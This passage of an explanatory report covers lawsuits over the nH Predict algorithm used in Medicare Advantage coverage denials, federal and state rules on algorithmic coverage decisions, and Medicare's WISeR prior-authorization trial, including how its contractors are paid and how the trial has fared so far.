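The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), issued in August, let four of the eight claims continue. The members had already conceded that federal law displaced three of the other four. The surviving claims include the same two contract claims as in Minnesota, and the judge relied heavily on Tunheim's reasoning, so the two rulings don't independently support each other.

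The judge departed from Tunheim on unjust enrichment, a claim that a company has unfairly kept someone's money. UnitedHealth's members had said that the company kept money it owed for their care, and a judge can't assess that without deciding what Medicare covers. Humana's members said they had paid for individual reviews that they never received. That version survived because a judge only needs to read the contract. (One sentence of the ruling states that federal law displaces this claim, but the judge's reasoning and final order allow it to continue.)

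Humana's members can also pursue a fraud claim. They say that Humana should have told them before they enrolled that an algorithm would decide their coverage, and that had they known, they would have refused the plan or paid less for it.

Humana argued that the document describing its coverage was not a contract. The judge rejected this, partly because Humana had told members the document was "part of our contract with you". But Humana's members may find it harder than UnitedHealth's members to prove what their insurer promised. The judge accepted that Humana had promised an individual assessment by medical professionals, but did not quote a sentence in which Humana said so.

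The members want to represent everyone who bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, including people who never asked for post-acute care. Humana says this could mean millions of people and that their claims are unsuitable for a single case. The members' lawyers had until 25 June 2026 to ask for permission to represent the group, but told the court in May that they needed more time, according to a July 2026 order from the Kentucky court. Once they ask, Humana plans to question the named patients and their relatives. It may also question former naviHealth employees, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2026), so some of the people who criticised the company may have to repeat their accounts under oath.

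Two shareholder groups also sued UnitedHealth in August 2026. According to Hughes (2026), in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*, they mainly allege that the company misled investors, shut down an internal audit of Medicare billing and ignored security weaknesses before a cyberattack. These allegations have little to do with whether naviHealth wrongly refused care.

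### Which allegations remain unproven

As in the Cigna case, the judges in Minnesota and Kentucky had to take the patients' allegations as true, so neither ruling is evidence that the patients are right. For example, Tunheim was describing the complaint when he wrote in his introduction that the denials "resulted in worsening injuries and death in some cases".

No court has found that any of the following allegations against UnitedHealth or Humana is true.

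| Allegation | Best public evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict decided coverage in place of physicians | A naviHealth medical director cited the estimate in Walter's case | Proof that estimates determined decisions at UnitedHealth or Humana, neither of which insured Walter |
| naviHealth punished staff who departed from the estimates | The 1 percent target and former employees' accounts | Disciplinary records that separate missed targets from other problems |
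| The insurers kept issuing denials to wear patients down | Bent's three denials and the twelve that Merkley alleges | Instructions to staff, or data on why the insurers tried again |
| They paid late appeals to keep cases out of court | The patients' complaints | Records of why the insurers gave up those cases |
| Denials injured or killed patients | What happened to patients such as Gary Bent afterwards | Medical evidence that more care would have prevented the harm |
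| Members paid too much for their plans | The lawyers' theory | An estimate of what members would have paid had they known about the tool |

The evidence is strongest for pressure on naviHealth's staff, because the company doesn't dispute that the target existed. The evidence is weakest for the claim that insurers paid late appeals to avoid the courts. The "90 percent error rate" is also unproven, and UnitedHealth says the appeal figures behind it seem to include other companies' plans.

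A trial could answer some of these questions, but either insurer might settle with its members first. The members could then receive money without a court deciding whether the software or a physician made the decisions about their care.

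## Rules on algorithms in coverage, and Medicare's own trial of them

If UnitedHealth and Humana settle, regulators will have to decide how insurers may use software like nH Predict. Medicare has had rules on this since 2024, and several states have passed their own. Since January 2026, Medicare has also been hiring technology companies to review requests for care with the help of AI. It pays them a share of what it saves when the care doesn't go ahead.

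naviHealth's 2023 target, which required coordinators to keep stays within 1 percent of the projected days, is a good test of these rules. A regulator who opened a patient's file would find a coordinator's notes, a physician's signature and a reference to Medicare's criteria. The target was in the coordinators' performance goals, and the public knows about it because reporters obtained them.

### What Medicare requires of private plans

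CMS proposed its main rule in December 2022, three months before the first STAT article, and issued it in April 2023. Under the rule, which took effect in January 2024, a plan may write its own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and it must publish them with the evidence behind them. When deciding whether care is necessary, the plan must consider the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes.

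In February 2024, CMS told insurers in written answers to their questions that a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a facility, but can't end payment based on that prediction alone. Someone has to reassess the patient before the plan issues a termination notice. The software also can't apply criteria that the plan hasn't published.

Under this guidance, a medical director could not refuse Frances Walter further care just because the algorithm had projected 16.6 days. But a coordinator could review the woman with the broken hip on day 15, note that she can walk 50 feet with a frame, and refer her case to a physician, who ends coverage. The plan would have reassessed her, and the decision would not rest on the prediction alone. The coordinator might still have approved another week if the patient had not been over her target, and the file would not show this.

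CMS could argue that such a target works as an unpublished coverage criterion, but it would first have to find the target. NaviHealth would presumably repeat what it told reporters, that the figure applied to patients as a group and never to an individual's care.

In June 2024, the sixth month of the new rule, insurers were still reversing 95 percent of the nursing facility denials that patients appealed, according to the inspector general's data. The rule had therefore not fixed insurers' first reviews by then, but the data can't show whether those reviews would have been worse without the rule.

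### The safeguards Medicare dropped

In November 2024, the outgoing Biden administration proposed stricter rules, under which plans that used AI or other automated systems would have had to make sure those systems gave members equitable access to care. The proposal would also have barred internal coverage criteria that had no clinical benefit and served only to reduce the use of care.

CMS finalised other parts of the proposal in April 2025, under the Trump administration, but left these out. It acknowledged broad interest in regulating AI and did not rule out returning to the subject. One change it did adopt generally stops a plan from withdrawing its approval of a hospital admission because of information it gathered after giving that approval.

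The equity safeguard would probably have missed naviHealth's target, because a plan can shorten everyone's stay without treating any group worse than another. The ban on criteria that served only to reduce care came closer to covering it, since regulators would have had to ask why a plan had a criterion. But a staff target isn't a coverage criterion, and naviHealth could have defended the target as a way to get patients home sooner.

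Deadlines for answering prior authorization requests took effect for most public-sector health plans in January 2026 (Undark, 2026). Private insurers have also voluntarily promised the administration to require fewer approvals, including for colonoscopies and cataract surgery, though neither procedure has much to do with post-acute care.

### What plans have to publish

The regulation that set those deadlines also requires Medicare Advantage plans to publish figures on prior authorization every year, starting in March 2026. Plans must post the share of requests they approved, denied, and approved after an appeal, and how long decisions took. But they may combine all medical services into one set of figures, which would have hidden the rise in UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials that the Senate staff found.

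Medicare's pilot to collect figures for each service should help with that, but it wouldn't reveal a length-of-stay target, because such a target affects when payments end, not whether the plan approves admission. To detect one, a regulator would need the projected date, the date of the termination notice and the discharge date for each stay.

In its 2026 reports, HHS OIG not only asked CMS for data but also recommended that the agency find out why denial and overturn rates for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals vary so much, and act on the answer. According to Henry, in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, HHS OIG also recommended that CMS address problems in first reviews for nursing facilities and examine why plans refused nursing home residents so much more often than other people.

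CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations on rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals. The pilot suggests that CMS accepts part of the argument for better data. CMS has not begun a similar effort to explain the differences between insurers, which would require asking companies how they manage their reviewers.

In July 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee approved the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, which would reform prior authorization in Medicare Advantage and increase oversight of it. Henry reports for the American Medical Association, which supports the bill, that a second House committee passed it as part of another measure.

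### State laws on algorithms in coverage

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, targets tools that work like nH Predict. Software that an insurer uses to judge medical necessity must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and can't base its decision solely on group data. Only a physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on medical grounds. State regulators can inspect the software, and insurers must periodically review its performance.

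Three other states took different approaches.

| Law | In force | Main requirement | Would it catch a target like naviHealth's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly"; the state can audit how they use such systems | Possibly, because a target would be evidence that the projection played a part |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Limits similar to California's; insurers report to the state whether they used such software in a refusal | It would show which refusals involved the tool, but not the pressure on staff |
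| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal and exercise independent judgment | Probably not, because the target applied to coordinators |

California's inspectors might find a target if they asked how managers used the software as well as how it worked, but SB 1120 does not require them to ask.

None of these laws protects the patients in the nH Predict dispute, because federal law displaces state rules on how Medicare Advantage plans judge claims. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves. These laws mainly help people who buy their own insurance or whose employer buys it for them.

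The federal government has also tried to restrain state AI laws in general. A budget bill would have banned states from enforcing them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order can't repeal a state law, and Arizona's would be awkward to challenge as an AI law because it limits reliance on recommendations from any source.

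### Audits and the Texas investigation

CMS audits private plans and can fine them, stop them from enrolling members or end their contracts. In response to the Senate report, two insurers cited good audit results in their defence. These audits compare a plan's decisions with Medicare's rules, so they can catch a refusal that the patient's records don't support. They are less likely to catch pressure on the staff who write those records. The lawsuits, the Senate inquiry and the inspector general's reports have not revealed any federal penalty for relying on an algorithm.

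State attorneys general can order insurers to hand over evidence. In October 2026, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into UnitedHealth, alleging "deceptive and unlawful practices" that keep Texans from getting necessary care. *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that Paxton sent the company civil investigative demands, which are legal orders of this kind. He is looking for possible violations of the state's law against deceptive trade practices, among other laws.

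Paxton alleges that UnitedHealth pays nursing homes to keep its members out of hospital. The cost of a patient's return to hospital is one of the few financial reasons a plan has to avoid ending care too soon, and such payments, if made, would weaken that reason. Good nursing can also prevent hospital stays, so the payments alone wouldn't prove that anyone went without treatment.

An investigation like this could uncover a target set for staff, because prosecutors can ask for internal goals and emails that routine auditors would ignore. UnitedHealth may argue that federal law bars Texas from policing its Medicare Advantage decisions. No court has ruled on Paxton's allegations.

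### How insurers oversee their own AI

For now, insurers do much of the checking themselves. Medicare Advantage plans must have a committee, led by a medical director and made up mostly of practising physicians, that reviews their prior authorization policies every year. UnitedHealth also has an AI Review Board, and it must produce the board's documents about nH Predict in the Minnesota lawsuit.

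Michelle Mello and colleagues concluded in *Health Affairs* in January 2026 that insurers and health care providers had not yet done enough to ensure responsible use of AI in these reviews. They saw real benefits in the technology but worried that people reviewing its output might not understand it or might defer to it too readily.

Outside contractors make oversight harder for an insurer's board. In a 2025 survey of health insurers in 16 states, 83 percent were working with other companies to bring AI into their operations, according to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). A board could examine a contractor's software thoroughly and never see the performance goals of the staff who use it. It could approve nH Predict in good faith as a planning tool while managers at naviHealth were using it to set targets. To prevent this,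 the board would have to review how the contractor rewards and disciplines those staff, and would need the power to make managers change it.

### Medicare starts its own trial

Traditional Medicare has seldom made doctors ask for approval in advance, known as prior authorization. In 2023, less than 1 percent of its spending under Part B, which covers doctors and outpatient care, went to services that needed it, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) describes the new trial as one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in the programme's history.

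WISeR began on 1 January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a private company handles the reviews using its own algorithm, as Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports. The services under review include steroid injections for back pain, neck fusion, some knee surgery for arthritis, implanted nerve stimulators, treatments for incontinence and impotence, and skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds.

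CMS tried to choose services that can safely wait and already have published coverage criteria. It avoided emergency care and repeated treatments such as weekly physical therapy. The trial excludes post-acute care, so the companies have no length of stay to predict. About 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of the services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). CMS has since postponed the trial for two of the services, including deep brain stimulation.

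A doctor who plans one of these procedures can ask the company for approval first. If the company agrees, Medicare will normally pay. If it refuses, the doctor can send the request again as often as she likes and discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. If she doesn't ask first, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that an appeal is possible only after the doctor has performed the procedure and billed for it. Procedures involving stimulators cost Medicare an average of $17,200 in 2024. Few doctors will want to perform one after a refusal in the hope of winning an appeal, and few patients will want to risk the bill. Many refusals may therefore never be appealed, even when the patient would have won.

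### How the companies earn their money

CMS pays the companies when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. Its description of the method amounts to this formula:

Payment per refusal = s × m × (1 − b) × P

P is the average Medicare paid for the service in that region over the previous 12 months, adjusted to current prices. The term b is the share of such claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors were already refusing as unnecessary, so the company isn't paid for savings that Medicare would have made anyway. The company's share of the savings is s, and m adjusts for the quality of its work.

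The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the trial, puts the companies' share at up to 20 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. With a 20 percent share, a b of 3 percent (CMS's example figure) and no quality deduction, a company reviewing a request for a stimulator at the average price of $17,200 earns 0.20 × 0.97 × $17,200, or about $3,340, if it refuses and the refusal stands, and nothing if it approves.

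If the doctor tries again and succeeds, or performs the procedure and wins an appeal, the company doesn't keep the money. Several refusals of the same request within 120 days count as one. These rules stop a company from profiting by refusing the same request repeatedly, and they give it a reason to avoid refusals that a doctor will challenge successfully. They don't affect wrongful refusals that nobody challenges.

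The quality adjustment is supposed to deal with that. CMS audits a company's decisions against Medicare's criteria, measures its speed, and surveys doctors and patients. But EFF found in the records that low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. In the stimulator example, the largest cut would lower the payment from about $3,340 to $3,000. A company that refused 100 requests could make up the loss by refusing 12 more, if those refusals stood.

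CMS can also withhold payments, demand a plan to correct problems or remove the company from the trial. Removal would hurt a company that hopes to keep the work until 2031 far more than a 10 percent cut. How much these powers deter wrongful refusals depends on whether CMS looks for such refusals and acts when it finds them.

### Whether this recreates the insurers' incentive

The formula gives the companies much the same incentive as Medicare Advantage plans have. A refusal that stands earns the companies money, and saves the plans money, whether or not the patient needed the care. CMS describes the payments as a share of the savings from unnecessary services, but the formula counts every refusal that stands as such a saving.

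In one respect, WISeR companies have less to lose from refusing treatment than an insurer does. An insurer that refuses a steroid injection pays for whatever the patient has instead, and for the hospital stay if the patient's condition worsens, while a WISeR company pays for neither. CMS intends to monitor hospital stays, deaths and the use of alternatives such as surgery and painkillers, but the results affect a company only through its quality score or disciplinary action.

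Their incentive is weaker in other respects. A company gets at most a fifth of the saving, while a Medicare Advantage plan keeps what it doesn't spend. The company also can't write its own coverage criteria, and CMS can see how it handles every request. The ordinary contractors that review claims for traditional Medicare have no stake in the savings, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews.

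Medicare has paid reviewers this way before. According to DLA Piper, auditors who earned contingency fees issued denials that led to a large backlog of appeals.

A human clinician has to review every refusal at these companies, while software may approve a request on its own. Insurers cite the same safeguard, and it has the same weakness if managers press the clinicians to refuse requests. Suppose a company told its reviewers to refuse 30 percent of requests. CMS's audits might find that too many of the refusals broke Medicare's criteria, but in borderline cases a reviewer could meet the quota without making an obvious mistake. To find the quota, auditors would have to ask how the company assesses its reviewers.

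WISeR is a government programme, so EFF could use public-records law to obtain the six companies' agreements with CMS and the guide to their audits. Those who tried to investigate naviHealth could not have requested its performance goals that way.

### The first months

The launch went badly. About a month beforehand, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter in early February, some for as long as 23 days, although the contractor, Genzeon, was supposed to decide within three. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes the letters CMS sent to four of the six contractors about such problems.

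The letter to Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following the rules. Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. Genzeon accepted responsibility for its backlog and told CMS it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, the Arizona contractor, blamed technical problems and a late start, but said these had not affected its clinical reviews.

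Doctors described patients in tears as they waited for spinal procedures. Sixteen Washington hospitals reported in April that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. The hospital association ran that survey, and unhappy doctors are the most likely to fill in feedback forms, so neither the survey nor the forms can show how often patients suffered, but CMS's own letters confirm the delays. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) also reports that doctors and patients found the trial "horrendous".

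In Texas, 62 percent of requests were approved at first, rising to 84 percent after human review, according to AASM, an association of sleep medicine specialists. AASM took the figures from EFF's lawsuit, which had taken them from *The Washington Post*. If the figures are right, human reviewers approved more than half of the requests not approved at first, so they weren't simply accepting the software's recommendations. The critics compare the 84 percent with a 92 percent approval rate in Medicare Advantage, but that rate covers every kind of service, while CMS chose the services in its trial because it suspected overuse.

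The best evidence on the trial's effects is a study by Neprash and Barnett, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the changes over the first six months.

| Service | Six trial states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | Fell 7% | Rose 14% |
| Other services in the trial | Fell 22% | Fell 4% |
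| Services CMS planned to include but didn't | Fell 2% | Rose 5% |

The services in the last row, which the trial left out, didn't change significantly. If doctors in the six states had been doing fewer procedures of this kind for some other reason, those services should have fallen sharply too, so the trial probably caused most of the drop.

It isn't clear how much of that drop came from refusals. Some patients may have been waiting for an answer, and some doctors may have stopped offering the procedures to avoid the paperwork. The effect faded in the second quarter, possibly because the backlog shrank or because doctors learned what the companies wanted to see. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing procedures would have helped the patients.

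### The argument over WISeR

Medicare's case for the trial starts with the fact that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by doing more. CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasted. Unnecessary operations can also injure patients. CMS spokesperson Alexx Pons told KFF Health News that the trial and the insurers' promise to cut back prior authorization "serve the same goal of protecting patients and Medicare dollars."

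Earlier experience gives CMS some support. After Medicare began requiring approval for a few outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, its half-yearly spending on them fell by almost a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later, according to CMS. A trial of prior authorization for routine ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. These results support prior authorization by contractors who had no share in the savings, but they are weak evidence about reviewers who earn more by refusing requests.

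Critics object to the payment method and to the extra work. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (AcademyHealth and Yaver, 2026) argues that the trial puts up administrative barriers and delays care for the patients who need it most. The trial may also save less than the spending figures suggest. Skin substitutes made up 83 percent of Medicare's spending on the chosen services in 2024, mainly because their price had risen steeply. CMS has separately cut that price across the country, which doesn't require anyone to refuse care, and KFF notes that the agency expects spending on skin substitutes to fall by nearly 90 percent.

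Medicare could test the payment formula by paying the companies in three states a fixed fee per review, keeping the formula in the other three, and having independent doctors read a random sample of refusals from each group. If the companies on the formula refused more patients who met Medicare's criteria, the formula would be the likely reason. With only six companies, differences between them could distort the result, so it would be better to switch each company to the other method partway through.

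According to EFF, a planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions to the trial, along with drugs that have no public coverage criteria. Patients can't safely wait for some of these, and without public criteria an auditor would find it much harder to show that a refusal was wrong.

Congress may end WISeR before that. In May 2026, GAO concluded that the notice launching the trial was a rule that CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect (*U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, 2026). The health department had called the notice guidance. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee voted to cut off the trial's funding (Olsen, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026). A month later, Senate Republicans defeated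 a Democratic attempt to repeal it (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

The spending bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary law that kept the trial running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.
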